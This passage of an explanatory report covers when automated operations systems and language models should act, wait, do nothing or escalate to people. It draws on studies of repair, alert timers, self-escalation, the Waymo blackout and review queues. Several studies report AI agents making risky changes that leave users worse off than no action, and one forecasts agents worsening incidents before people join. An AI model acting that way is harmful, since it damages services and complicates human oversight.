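α is the share of faults needing a person that the system wrongly handles with a restart, and β is the share of faults a restart would fix for which it unnecessarily pages someone. Limits of 5% on α and 10% on β give boundaries of 18 for restarting and 0.105 for paging. Two positives in a row take the ratio to 20, so the system triggers a restart. One negative takes it to 0.125, which is slightly too high to page someone.

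QuantEcon simulated the test with these limits on artificial data and got error rates of 1.2% and 2.2%, after an average of 1.6 observations. The last observation usually carries the ratio well past the boundary, so the test is more accurate than its settings require. In 1948 Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average.

An operations team may not know which error rates to ask for, but it can use the costs of mistakes and observations to work out when to stop waiting. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald’s Problem* gives an example with two hypotheses, in which choosing the wrong one costs 25 and each observation costs 1.25. The best policy is to keep observing while the probability of one hypothesis is between 0.26 and 0.79. Doubling the cost of an observation cuts the average number of observations from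 3.3 to 1.5 and raises the expected total cost from 7.6 to 10.4. If each observation costs more than 4.24, the best policy is to decide immediately, whatever the probability.

For the payment service, if each check costs 2, the same calculation gives boundaries of about 0.51 and 0.93. The lower boundary is below the 0.63 for a single check because the system can follow an encouraging result with another check. If the system starts from 0.8, either result of the first check crosses a boundary, so it checks once, and the total expected cost is 6.8.

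This reasoning holds only if the checks are independent. Suppose a restart's chance of working starts at 0.3 and a positive check raises it to 0.66, at which the system should still page someone. If a second monitor repeats the first one's reading and the system counts it as new evidence, the estimate rises to 0.90 and the system restarts. The true chance is still 0.66, so the restart has an expected loss of 20, twice that of a page.

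### Learning from failed repairs

A failed repair is also evidence, since it makes some faults less likely. In Shani and Meek's 2009 model of automated repair, a partially observable Markov decision process, the controller updates its probability for each fault after every repair and every message from the monitors.

The test of this idea used a simulator where faults and repairs come in levels. A repair fixes a fault at its own level 70% of the time, lower-level faults more often, and higher-level faults never. Each repair costs four times as much as one a level below, so the costs for four levels are 4, 16, 64 and 256. Calling a technician is the final action and ends the case.

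Suppose a machine is equally likely to have a level-one or a level-four fault. If a level-one repair fails, the probability of a level-one fault falls to 0.23, and after a second failure to 0.08. A third attempt has about a 6% chance of working, but it is still worthwhile because it costs 4 and might avoid a repair that costs 256.

Experts usually write simpler rules for such systems. The controller picks a starting level from the first error message, tries each repair a fixed number of times and then moves up a level. Shani and Meek wanted to improve on those rules without experimenting on live machines, where a bad choice could do harm, so they used only the existing controller's logs.

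The logs record messages and repairs but not the true faults. The Baum-Welch algorithm, a statistical procedure, estimates from these records what the hidden faults were like. Before trusting the model, the researchers used it to predict the old controller's average cost and compared the prediction with the logs. They suggest that a difference of more than 20% may mean the model is wrong. They also recommend assuming that a repair doesn't work on a fault if the logs never show it working, so that gaps in the records make the new policy more cautious.

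With four faults and four kinds of error message, the average simulated cost was 221.6 under the expert's rules and 141.5 under the learned policy. A model that started from the true faults reached 136.8. When the monitors could send only two kinds of message, the learned policy's average cost rose to 172.3, so the more detailed messages saved about 31 per repair. A policy based only on the latest message averaged 239.5, more than the expert's rules, which kept track of what had already failed.

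The simulator used the same assumptions as the model, so savings in a real data centre could be smaller. The model also excludes faults that spread between machines. For these, Shani and Meek cite 2005 work on networks by Joshi and colleagues, who assumed that the chances of detecting and repairing each fault were already known.

### Bayesian self-escalation

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) gives a rule that applies the same mathematics to a small language model. The model can stop partway through an answer and pass the question to a stronger model rather than to a person.

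As the small model writes, a separate predictor estimates the probability b that the finished answer will be right. The predictor uses signals such as how evenly the model's probability is spread over the possible next words, and it learns from past answers that people or tests have marked right or wrong. The stronger model is right with probability q. Escalating costs γ, a wrong final answer costs L, and each further step by the small model costs κ. With n steps left, the two options have these expected costs:

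- Escalate now: γ + (1 − q)L
- Finish the answer: nκ + (1 − b)L

Escalation is better when the first is smaller. Subtracting L from both and dividing by L gives the rule:

**escalate when b < q − γ/L + nκ/L**

When no steps are left, this is the same as the earlier rule for a fallible engineer, p < h − c_l / c_w, with different symbols. The extra term raises the threshold early on because it accounts for the work still to be done.

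This version compares escalating now with finishing the answer. It leaves out the option of writing a little more and then deciding, which can be worth a lot. Shaikh therefore also calculates the best policy by working backwards from the last step, and proves that this policy also has a threshold at every step.

In a simulation, the small model was right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, with up to 40 steps per answer. The penalty was 1 for a mistake, 0.15 for escalating and 0.002 for each step. The simple rule had a threshold of 0.83 at the first step, so it escalated 62% of questions almost immediately. The best policy kept its threshold between 0.02 and 0.08 until the final step, when it rose to 0.75. At a probability of 0.5, the best policy would therefore let the small model continue if it was halfway through, but escalate at the final step instead of giving the answer.

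| Policy | Questions escalated | Correct answers | Computing cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 68% | 93.4% | 0.129 |
| Best policy | 40% | 96.0% | 0.111 |

The 96% is higher than the stronger model's 90% only because that model was equally good at easy and hard questions in the simulation. Waiting also depends on a low penalty for each step. When Shaikh made the penalty ten times as large, the best policy was to escalate almost regardless of the evidence during the first 20 steps. An outage in which every minute is expensive is more like this second case.

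Errors that looked like successes did the most damage. When 30% of the small model's wrong answers gave the same signals as correct ones, overall accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also escalated only 37% of the time, down from 47%, when it should have escalated more. Correlated signals did less damage. They made the predictor overconfident, but the policy still cost slightly less than a rule that escalated on a single bad reading.

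Shaikh then tried a simplified version on 257 programming tasks, using two Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the larger one 80.9%, including 54 of the 97 tasks the smaller one failed. Escalating partway through reached about 75% accuracy with 30% fewer generated tokens (short pieces of text) than letting the smaller model finish and then escalating its least certain answers. That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, but the larger model needs more computation per token, so the saving in computation could be quite different.

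The test used one fixed threshold, so it did not show whether waiting, as the best policy does, improves results in practice. The evidence also improved slowly over the course of an answer, so early decisions to escalate relied on weaker evidence. At the start, the predictor was no better than chance at telling eventual successes from failures. By the end, it ranked a success above a failure 76% of the time.

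To use the rule to decide when to page an engineer, a team would have to change more than the value of γ. The stronger model is always available and costs the same each time, whereas an engineer may take minutes to respond and may already be busy. An agent can keep searching for evidence while it waits for a person's answer, which reduces the delay.

### Timers that delay a page

Operations tools generally use a simpler method and hold an alert for a few minutes before telling anyone. Some timers give the fault time to clear. Splunk's *Configure a Waiting Room for incidents* describes a hold that closes the incident without a page if the fault resolves in time, and otherwise sends the incident to the responsible team. Matching rules determine which alerts go into the waiting room, so urgent ones can bypass it.

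PagerDuty's *Auto-Pause Incident Notifications* uses machine learning to pick out alerts that usually clear quickly and pause their notifications. SolarWinds' *Auto Pause Transient Alerts (APTA)* is similar, and keeps the paused alerts visible so that a person can trigger one early.

Such a timer is worthwhile if enough alerts clear before it runs out. At the payment service, a page counts as much as 10 minutes of delay, so paging at once has a penalty of 10. If the system waits d minutes first, an alert that clears needs no page, while one that doesn't clear has a penalty of 10 + d. Waiting is better if the share of alerts that clear in that time is more than d / (10 + d). For a five-minute wait, more than one in three alerts must clear.

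A timer can pass this test and still be too long. Suppose that out of 100 alerts, 40 clear within the first two minutes and another 10 clear by the five-minute mark. The average loss is 7.5 with a five-minute timer and 7.2 with a two-minute timer. Of the 60 alerts still open after two minutes, only 10 will clear in the next three, which is too few to justify three more minutes of outage. How long an alert has stayed open is evidence of whether it will clear soon, so a team can use its alert history to find when to stop waiting.

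Other timers delay a page to allow time for a diagnosis. In *Wait for investigation*, the company incident.io describes one that holds a page until an AI investigation produces its first hypothesis or a time limit passes. The company recommends a limit of three to five minutes, about as long as the first hypothesis usually takes. The system skips the wait if a person sends the page, no investigation will run or the investigation fails. Google also limits the time for gathering context on an alert.

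Delaying the page may gain little if the system could investigate while the engineer responds. An engineer who takes five minutes to respond would find the hypothesis ready. Waiting is more useful when the alert may clear in the meantime. If it does, incident.io's system cancels the page. For a service that can be down for only 13 minutes a quarter, a five-minute hold followed by a five-minute response uses more than three-quarters of that time.

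ServiceNow's *Reducing Unnecessary Incidents with a Simple Timer* describes a feature, released in December 2025, that waits before opening an incident. It suggests waiting 5 to 10 minutes for infrastructure alerts, so that automatic repairs can finish, and 3 to 5 minutes for performance alerts, which may be brief spikes. AI agents can collect diagnostic information during the wait. The system then checks the alert again and opens an incident only if the alert still meets set conditions, such as being open and critical.

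### Stale evidence and spreading faults

A diagnosis can become wrong while the alert stays open, so rechecking the alert is not enough. Suppose the payment service's check comes back positive, which puts the restart's chance of working at 0.95, but the system then waits several minutes before acting. If there is more than a 12% chance that the fault has since become one that a restart can't fix, the restart's chance of working is below the 0.833 threshold and the system should page a person. A system that waits should therefore record when it obtained each result and, before acting, repeat any check that could be out of date.

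When a fault is spreading, each minute of waiting also does more harm than the last. The earlier calculation allowed just over five minutes for the check because each minute of outage counted as 1 unit of harm. If retries overload other services, so that the first minute counts as 1, the second as 2 and the third as 3, a three-minute check adds 6 units of harm, which is more than the 5.2 the check is worth. The check would then be worthwhile only if it took about two minutes or less.

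The consequences of the other options can also change during the wait. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* makes this point about patients, whose treatment threshold moves as they improve or deteriorate. A restart that was harmless when one program was failing may remove needed capacity once its neighbours are overloaded. A timer should therefore end early if the alert becomes more severe or other services start to fail, and the system should then compare its options again under the new conditions.

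A spreading fault can itself lengthen the wait. Splunk's *Auto-pause and high alert lag settings* warns that a single incident with enough alerts can cause alerts to lag, and advises customers to stay below 150 messages a minute. A five-minute hold could last longer than five minutes during the kind of outage where delay does the most harm.

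## Leaving a system alone

The fault behind the payment service's 3 a.m. alert may clear by itself. Suppose it causes a loss of 40 if it persists untreated and none if it clears. If r is the probability that it clears, leaving the service alone has an expected loss of (1 − r) × 40. Paging someone has a loss of 10, so leaving the service alone is better than paging when r is above 0.75. Restarting it has an expected loss of 12, so leaving it alone is better than restarting when r is above 0.7.

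If c_f is the cost of a fault that persists and c_l is the cost of escalating, inaction beats a page when

**r > 1 − c_l / c_f**

If a persistent fault would do less harm than paging the engineer, the right-hand side is negative, and the system should not send the page even if the fault is certain to persist. A fault on one spare machine among hundreds could be an example.

With a false alert there is nothing to fix, so r is 1 and a restart can only interrupt a healthy service. Doing nothing can also be best when the available repairs are bad. If the restart had only a 0.3 chance of working, its expected cost would be 42, compared with 40 for leaving alone a fault that is certain to persist. Paging an engineer would still make sense if they had a better remedy, but not if the fault was in another company's network and they could only wait for that company to fix it.

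### How often alerts clear by themselves

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. Of the high-severity incidents, 19.7% recovered by themselves, for example because an automatic retry succeeded. That figure excludes false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative AI services and 3.8% in Microsoft's other cloud services. If the 11.0% and 19.7% rates both applied to the payment service, about 29% of its alerts would need no repair. Ignoring every alert would then cost about 29 per alert, nearly three times as much as paging.

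Another Microsoft study, *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025), found a higher share. It classified 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a service that runs AI models. Engineers resolved 75 of them (48%) by taking no action or only monitoring, usually because the fault was brief or fixed itself. These incidents still took up staff time. The 48% also overstates how many of them an automated system could safely have ignored, because an engineer who is watching a fault can step in if it gets worse, while a system that has closed the case cannot.

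Both figures come from serious incidents, and ordinary alerts are false far more often. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) examined nine days of alerts from more than 200 systems at a large internet company. Over 70% of the systems raised at least 200 alerts a minute on average, and some raised tens of thousands a day without any failure. Many of the false alerts were persistent, because someone had set a threshold so low that normal activity crossed it. Others were periodic, such as a burst each night when a machine restarted on schedule. For an alert during a planned restart, r may be close to 1, even if it is much lower for the average alert. A system should therefore estimate r separately for each type of alert and take planned work into account.

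Some faults look as though they will clear but don't. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a test for AI agents, mixes real faults with noise, meaning brief disturbances that end by themselves. It also includes *metastable failures*, which continue after their trigger has gone. In one, a hotel-booking application times out a connection after 50 milliseconds and retries up to 30 times. A short burst of processor load under heavy traffic makes requests time out, and the retries then keep the application overloaded. An operations system that closed the case when the burst ended would leave users with an outage. It should check that users' requests are succeeding again before it relies on self-recovery.

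### Repairs that do worse than nothing

If 60 out of 100 alerts would have cleared anyway and the service recovers after 80 of 100 restarts, the restarts account for only about 20 of the recoveries. Without a comparison against inaction, a team could credit them with all 80. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) describes this mistake in its own tests of automated network defenders. The defenders seemed to be blocking a simulated attacker until the tests included a defender that took no action, which revealed that the attacker was doing nothing.

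In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) compared automated operations systems with taking no action. They injected about sixty overlapping faults into each of three live applications and measured how many user requests failed or were slow, then ran the same faults with nobody responding. They tested 19 combinations of method and AI model, one of which was a set of fixed rules with no model. Seven left users worse off than no action did, the worst by 50%. The best reduced the harm by 23%. No combination repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, so most of the agents' changes carried a risk and brought little benefit.

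The test removes every fault after four to twelve minutes, which favours inaction. A real memory leak could go on much longer. The test also used low-cost models, and stronger ones may do better.

In *Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (2026), a simulated network defender that restored a machine after every report of a malicious process scored −8,124, worse than the −6,792 for doing nothing. It used up its allowance of restorations and was penalized for each additional one. Doing nothing was also a poor policy, since random actions scored −5,149.

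### Estimating the effect of not acting

Past incidents are a misleading guide to r, because engineers choose which alerts to leave alone. Suppose a team has had 100 minor alerts and 100 serious ones. Its engineers left 80 of the minor alerts alone, and 72 of those cleared. They left 20 of the serious ones alone, and 4 cleared. So 76% of the untreated alerts cleared, just above the payment service's threshold of 0.75. But the rate was 90% for minor alerts and 20% for serious ones. At those rates, only 55% would have cleared if the engineers had left all 200 alone.

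Severity is a *confounder* here, meaning it affects both the engineers' choice and the outcome. If the records include severity, the team can correct for it by estimating r separately for minor and serious alerts. The system should then ignore the minor ones and respond to the serious ones.

An experiment avoids the problem by choosing at random. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes Narya, a Microsoft system that did this in the company's Azure cloud. Azure rents out virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer. Narya predicts which computers will fail and picks a response, such as moving the virtual machines elsewhere or keeping new ones off the computer. About a fifth of its predictions are false. Narya assigned computers to responses at random and counted customer interruptions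 over the following days or weeks.

At least two of these experiments included taking no action (NoOp) as an option. One experiment dealt with disk-controller errors. In past records, 85% of computers with this error had failed within a week, so acting seemed clearly right. At first, though, acting made little difference because many computers failed before their virtual machines could be moved. After several months, the data showed that acting reduced interruptions by about 28%.

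In the other experiment, on disk timeouts, NoOp looked slightly better at first. From late March 2020, acting was consistently better, and Microsoft's engineers weren't sure why. Narya detected the change because it kept trying each option in a minimum share of cases, typically 5% or 10%. A team that had stopped testing after the early result would have kept leaving those computers alone.

Such experiments expose some customers to the worse option. During one cascading failure, one computer in the NoOp group had 106 interruptions. The experiments also need many cases. Even at Azure's scale, the median experiment took about a month to reach a clear result, and it would take far longer at a payment service with a few alerts a week.

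Microsoft's later system, Deoxys, learns from past records instead. It deals with computers that have stopped responding and was trained on 20,218 such events (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024, *DEOXYS*). One model predicts the downtime from the diagnostic signals, and another predicts which action the old policy would have taken. Deoxys subtracts each prediction from the actual result. If an action was taken more often than predicted and downtime was shorter than predicted, that is evidence that the action helped. In a live trial, average downtime was 53% lower than under the old policy.

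Deoxys waits a fixed time for a computer to recover, then either reboots it or moves its virtual machines. It has no option to do nothing after the wait. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these computers would recover without help, and they leave the question of when to act to future work. The 53% is therefore evidence about which repair to choose, and doesn't show how many repairs were necessary.

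A team could use the same method to study inaction, but only if its records include similar alerts that nobody acted on. If engineers have always restarted the service after a certain alert, no correction can supply the missing cases. A correction also can't account for anything the engineers noticed but did not record. The few minutes before an engineer responds provide some evidence because the fault is still untreated, but they don't show how many faults would have cleared later.

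### Outages that automatic repair prolonged

Levy and colleagues describe an Azure failure in which both inaction and repair went wrong. Azure's software estimated a 70% chance that a computer with 16 virtual machines would fail, but took no action. About 31 hours later, the computer's management software crashed and 17 virtual machines went offline. The controller tried a restart 58 minutes after that. It waited 15 minutes for confirmation that the restart had worked, received none, and then recreated the virtual machines on another computer. Engineers later suspected a faulty disk, which a restart would not have fixed. The failed repair took up 15 of the 74 minutes offline, and the delay before it took up most of the rest.

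Repeating a failed repair causes more interruptions. When a computer has failed more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys stops rebooting it, moves its virtual machines elsewhere and refers it to a person to investigate. Zhang and colleagues found that over 96% of the computers where this rule prevented a reboot were prone to errors that a reboot could not correct.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Lorin Hochstein (2026), who writes about software failures, responds to Boris Tane's proposal that AI agents should handle alerts first and page a person only when they are stuck. Hochstein thinks this will often work, but predicts that agents will one day make a complex incident worse before anyone joins it. Engineers would then have to understand the original fault and the agents' changes together, possibly while the agents were still making more. Hochstein cites no operations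 outage of this kind, but the forecast suggests letting engineers stop all automatic repairs with one command and see a list of those already made, as a precaution.

### When nobody answers

If no one answers a page, the system needs a default. It can hold, act, undo an earlier change or page someone else. For example, if the payment service's engineer has not replied after five minutes, the system should compare the remaining options afresh, because the first page can't be taken back.

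| Default | When it suits | Expected cost at the payment service |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The present state is safe | 20, if the fault has an even chance of clearing |
| Act | A repair is likely to work and a failure would do limited harm | 12 for a restart |
| Undo | The system has made a change that it can reverse | Not available, as it has changed nothing |
| Page someone else | Another person is likely to answer | 11.2, if that person answers 90% of the time |

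The last figure is 10 for the second page plus a 10% chance of having to restart anyway. If the second person answers less than 83% of the time, the system should restart at once, although it was right to page first. It should also consider why nobody answered, because a second page will fail too if the outage has disabled the paging service.

When a system holds, whatever is happening now continues. Holding is the usual choice when an approval request concerns something optional. If nobody approves the deletion of old data, for example, no harm follows. Holding is riskier when something is already wrong. *CAGE-1* (2026), a scheme for controlling business AI agents, gives the example of an agent that proposes to restart part of a degraded service. The controlled agent "holds or escalates when impact is uncertain". If it holds, the service remains degraded, and if the cause is a memory leak,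 it will get worse. A system that stops halfway through moving traffic may also leave the service in a state that nobody planned for. Driverless cars that stopped in San Francisco streets to wait for help had a similar problem.

By default, a system should undo a change that needs confirmation if nobody confirms it. Computers do this with new display settings, because a user who can no longer see the screen can't press a button to restore it. For security incidents, *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) describes an agent that acts alone only when it can reverse the action, as it can when it cuts off a live session. It prepares a script to undo each action it proposes, and it needs a person's permission to wipe data. If nobody answers, such an agent can still contain the attack temporarily and keep paging.

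Reversal often fails in practice. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) reviewed public reports on 50 systems for running AI agents. Rollback recovered the agent's work in only one of 15 reports, and some failed rollbacks also discarded the user's work. People are more likely to report a failure than a routine success, so the true recovery rate is probably higher. Still, a team should test a reversal under realistic conditions before making it the default.

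### Telling inaction from neglect

A team needs records to distinguish deliberate inaction from ignored alerts. Before an agent acts, *CAGE-1* requires a receipt that identifies the incident, the policy, the tool and the approver. A decision not to act needs a receipt too, listing the options the system compared, its estimate of r and the evidence for it, and a time to check the result. If nobody answered a page, the receipt should record that, so that no one later assumes a person agreed to the decision.

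The follow-up check tests whether the decision was right. If the fault is still there, the system should reopen the case. Over many cases, the checks also show whether the estimates of r are calibrated. If the system leaves alerts alone because it estimates a 90% chance that they will clear, but only 60% do, the true expected cost at the payment service is 16 instead of 4, and the system should have paged someone.

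If a system repeatedly takes no action on the same alert, a person should look into it, even if the alert clears each time. Either the alert is useless and someone should change its rule, or a real fault keeps coming back. Automatic filters can confuse the two. Yu and colleagues find persistent noise by adding an artificial alert that fires every minute and looking for real alerts that regularly appear alongside it. A fault that nobody has fixed for weeks would show the same pattern, so a team that uses such a filter should have someone review what it hides, starting with the alerts that have been firing longest. Their system also suggests changes to alert rules, and engineers accepted 375 of its 1,174 suggestions.

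## Sharing limited human attention

Paging the payment service's on-call engineer costs 10 if the engineer is free, but 20 if the engineer is busy with another incident and can't start for ten more minutes. The higher cost lowers the escalation threshold from 0.833 to 1 − 20/60, or 0.667. The restart's 0.8 chance of working is now above the threshold, so the system should restart the service, at an expected cost of 12, instead of paging the engineer.

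Even when the engineer is free, the expected loss from a page can exceed 10, because the page makes the engineer unavailable to other services. Suppose the incident would take 30 minutes, with a 20% chance that another alert arrives in that time. If one does, it waits 15 minutes on average. The expected loss to the other service is 3 (0.2 × 15), which raises the total for the page to 13, so the system should again choose to restart. A system that counts only the loss from its own alert leaves out those 3 units and escalates too often.

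Cases waiting for a person form a review queue, which grows quickly once cases arrive faster than people can handle them. If a team can handle ten cases a minute and nine arrive, most wait only briefly. If twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, so after an hour 120 cases are waiting and each new one waits 12 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

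Waymo (2026) later gave California's transport regulator a timeline. Some lights were out by noon, but the cars had few problems at first. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Some cars waited for answers at dark intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the total overstates the effect of the queue. Waymo doesn't say how many of the stops were at dark lights.

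*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) cites city records showing 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. One ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a stopped Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo told city supervisors that the surge in the cars' requests for confirmation had also delayed answers on the hotline, which people were using to try to get cars moved.

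The queue does not explain every problem, since firefighters had to move a Waymo car at about 2:20 p.m., well before the surge. The city also says that it is hard to separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

Early in its deployment, Waymo had less need to save remote workers' time. It set its rule for requesting confirmation then, and says the rule worked in smaller outages. On 20 December, Waymo kept the same rule even though each request caused more delay as the queue grew. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

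Waymo's remedy relies on the requests having a common cause. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, and a company director told city supervisors that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Instead of marking areas, Waymo could have made the cars less likely to request confirmation as the queue grew. It also added an internal alert for sudden increases in these requests.

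If one failed database sets off alerts in forty services, an automated operations system should escalate the database problem once instead of requesting approval for forty restarts. However, if the person responding gives a wrong answer, it affects all forty services.

### Why fixed thresholds fail

Content moderation has a permanent shortage of reviewers. In 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or four million per reviewer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, describe the usual way of choosing which posts reviewers see. Software estimates how harmful each post is, removes those above an upper threshold, keeps those below a lower one, and sends the rest to reviewers.

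In Lykouris and Weng's model, the platform makes three decisions:

- **Classification:** whether to keep or remove a new post for now.
- **Admission:** whether to add the post to the review queue.
- **Scheduling:** which waiting post a reviewer should look at next.

The software has access only to a post's type, while a reviewer can tell how harmful the post really is. A mistake by the software does harm in every period until a reviewer corrects it or people stop viewing the post. Let r be the average harm per period from the software's mistakes on a type of post, and ℓ the number of periods for which people view the post. A post that nobody reviews has an expected loss of r × ℓ. A post that waits d periods for a review has an expected loss of r × d, as long as the review comes before people stop viewing the post.

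A simple case shows why a fixed threshold fails. Suppose there is only one type of post, one post arrives each period, and a review takes two periods on average. If the platform sends nothing to reviewers, it loses r × ℓ on every post. If it sends everything, the queue grows by one post every two periods, and eventually reviews come too late to be useful. Lykouris and Weng prove that, over a long run, the platform then still loses at least two-thirds as much as with no reviews. If it immediately reviewed every second post instead, it would lose only half as much as with no reviews. A fixed threshold can't do this because posts of the same type all fall on the same side of it, so the platform reviews all of them or none.

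When there are many types of post, a threshold can determine which posts go to review, but it doesn't adapt when more posts arrive or fewer reviewers are at work. A threshold on average harm can also select the wrong posts. If every post of one type does a tiny amount of harm, the type is close to the borderline, but the software can remove all of them without a reviewer. A type that is clearly harmful on average may include many valuable posts that a reviewer could save.

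Lykouris and Weng's alternative compares what a review could save with the length of the queue. If Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, the rule is:

**admit the post when β × r × ℓ ≥ Q**

The constant β sets how long a queue the platform will accept. For a single type of post that people view for 100 periods, Lykouris and Weng's formula gives a β of 0.1. If r is 0.5, the platform admits new posts while no more than five are waiting. It accepts a longer queue for types of post where mistakes do more harm. Reviewers then work on the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, starting with its oldest post.

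Under this rule, the average extra loss compared with an ideal plan grows with the square root of the viewing time. If people view posts for four times as long, the extra loss roughly doubles, while under a fixed threshold it can quadruple. The proof holds even if the numbers of posts and reviewers change over time, as in a surge, but it assumes that reviewers are always right.

The platform also learns from reviews, and a queue can prevent it from learning about some types of content. In Lykouris and Weng's example, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but the platform doesn't yet know this about videos. People view videos for only a short time, so there is less to gain from reviewing one, and the videos start to arrive when many text posts are already waiting. The text queue stays longer, so reviewers almost certainly never get to a video. With no reviews of videos, the platform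 estimates their harm as zero and keeps them all.

This happens even though the platform estimates r generously for types it knows little about. Lykouris and Weng solve this by adding a separate queue that holds one post at a time. The platform fills it with a post whose type it might be misclassifying for lack of evidence, and reviewers handle that post first. An operations team could likewise reserve a little of its engineers' time for rare, minor alerts that would otherwise never reach the front of the queue.

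### A threshold that depends on the backlog

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out the best threshold for each length of queue. Their study, from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, considers a language model that answers questions and can pass some of them to human experts. There are three costs:

- a cost for each wrong answer that the system gives
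- a fee for each question that it sends to an expert
- a holding cost for each question in the queue, charged every round

Sending one more question to the experts has a *marginal cost of deferral*, which is the fee plus the expected increase in all later costs. The increase includes the time this question spends in the queue and the delay it causes to others. If M(b) is the marginal cost when b questions are already waiting, p the model's chance of being right and c_w the cost of a wrong answer, the best rule is:

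**escalate when p < 1 − M(b) / c_w**

This is the fixed-cost rule with M(b) replacing the constant cost of an escalation. M(b) depends on what the system will do later, so it is calculated by working backwards from the final round.

In the main tests, the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, the fee is 0.25 and the holding cost is 0.03 per round. A question arrives every round, but the experts finish a review in only 35% of rounds. If questions never had to queue, the threshold would be 0.75. In the final round, the formula gives 0.69 if no questions are waiting, 0.35 if four are and 0.09 if seven are. Thresholds are lower in earlier rounds because adding a question to the queue also delays questions that arrive later.

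A separate simulation varied only the experts' speed. The model alone was right 68% of the time. Answers from experts count as correct in the last column.

| Share of rounds in which experts can finish a review | Average threshold | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.27 | 77.1% |
| 40% | 0.51 | 84.5% |
| 60% | 0.66 | 90.7% |
| 80% | 0.76 | 96.0% |
| 100% | 0.875 | 99.4% |

The average queue contained less than one question however fast the experts worked, because the system escalated less when they were slow. But it then gave many more wrong answers. A team that looked only at queue length would see no sign of a staff shortage, so it should also track how far the system's threshold has fallen.

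### Learning only from escalated cases

The rule depends on how often the model is right at each level of confidence. Saketos and colleagues assume that the system has to learn this from the experts. It gets no feedback on whether the model was right when it gives the model's answer, and when it escalates, the feedback arrives only after the expert has finished, which takes longer when the queue is long.

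A system that relies on its current best estimate of a model's reliability can get stuck when that estimate is too high. If the first few answers at some confidence level happen to be right, the system may overestimate the model's reliability at that level and stop escalating those questions. It then gets no more evidence about them, so the estimate stays too high. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because the system keeps escalating and collecting evidence.

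The researchers' algorithm, KL-PBD, therefore assumes that the model is always wrong at a given confidence level until reviews show otherwise. It then uses the lowest accuracy that is reasonably consistent with the reviews. In a run of 100,000 questions, if experts have found 9 of 10 answers correct, the algorithm treats the accuracy as about 15%. After 90 of 100 it uses 68%, and after 900 of 1,000 it uses 84%. It also accounts for the queue by collecting less evidence when the experts are busy.

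Saketos and colleagues measure *regret*, the extra loss a system incurs compared with one that knows every accuracy from the start. If the accuracies are all clearly above or below the thresholds, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of questions, so going from 10,000 questions to 100 million only about doubles it. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root, so 100 times as many questions lead to about ten times the regret. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can do much better in either case.

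They tested the algorithm on school mathematics, competition mathematics and medical exam questions, with three small Qwen models. Each model answered every question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the medical questions, this confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the best model was right only 79% of the time. The table gives the best model's regret after 100,000 medical questions, on a scale where one wrong answer counts as 1.

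| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| KL-PBD, less cautious version | 40 |
| KL-PBD, standard version | 100 |
| Uses its best estimate of accuracy | 2,237 |
| Treats the share of agreeing answers as the accuracy | 2,579 |
| Less cautious version, but ignores the queue | 5,248 |

Ignoring the queue was the most harmful mistake here, but it had no effect when the researchers made the experts fast enough to finish every review within the round. The less cautious version of KL-PBD had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set. In the ninth, agreement was already a good guide to accuracy, so there was little to learn.

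Using the best estimate was also risky. For one model on the competition questions, this method's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs, depending largely on whether the early answers were misleading.

These tests used answer keys in place of human experts, so the expert answers were always right. The questions also arrived at a steady rate and were independent of each other. A power cut breaks both of these last two assumptions, because it produces many similar requests at once. Lykouris and Weng's rule is a better guide to such a surge, because its guarantee allows for arrivals that change over time.

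With repairs, evidence is missing for the cases that the system escalates, not the ones it handles itself. Unless engineers supply that evidence after each page, a pessimistic system could keep paging people about a fault that a restart would fix.

### Several agents and one person

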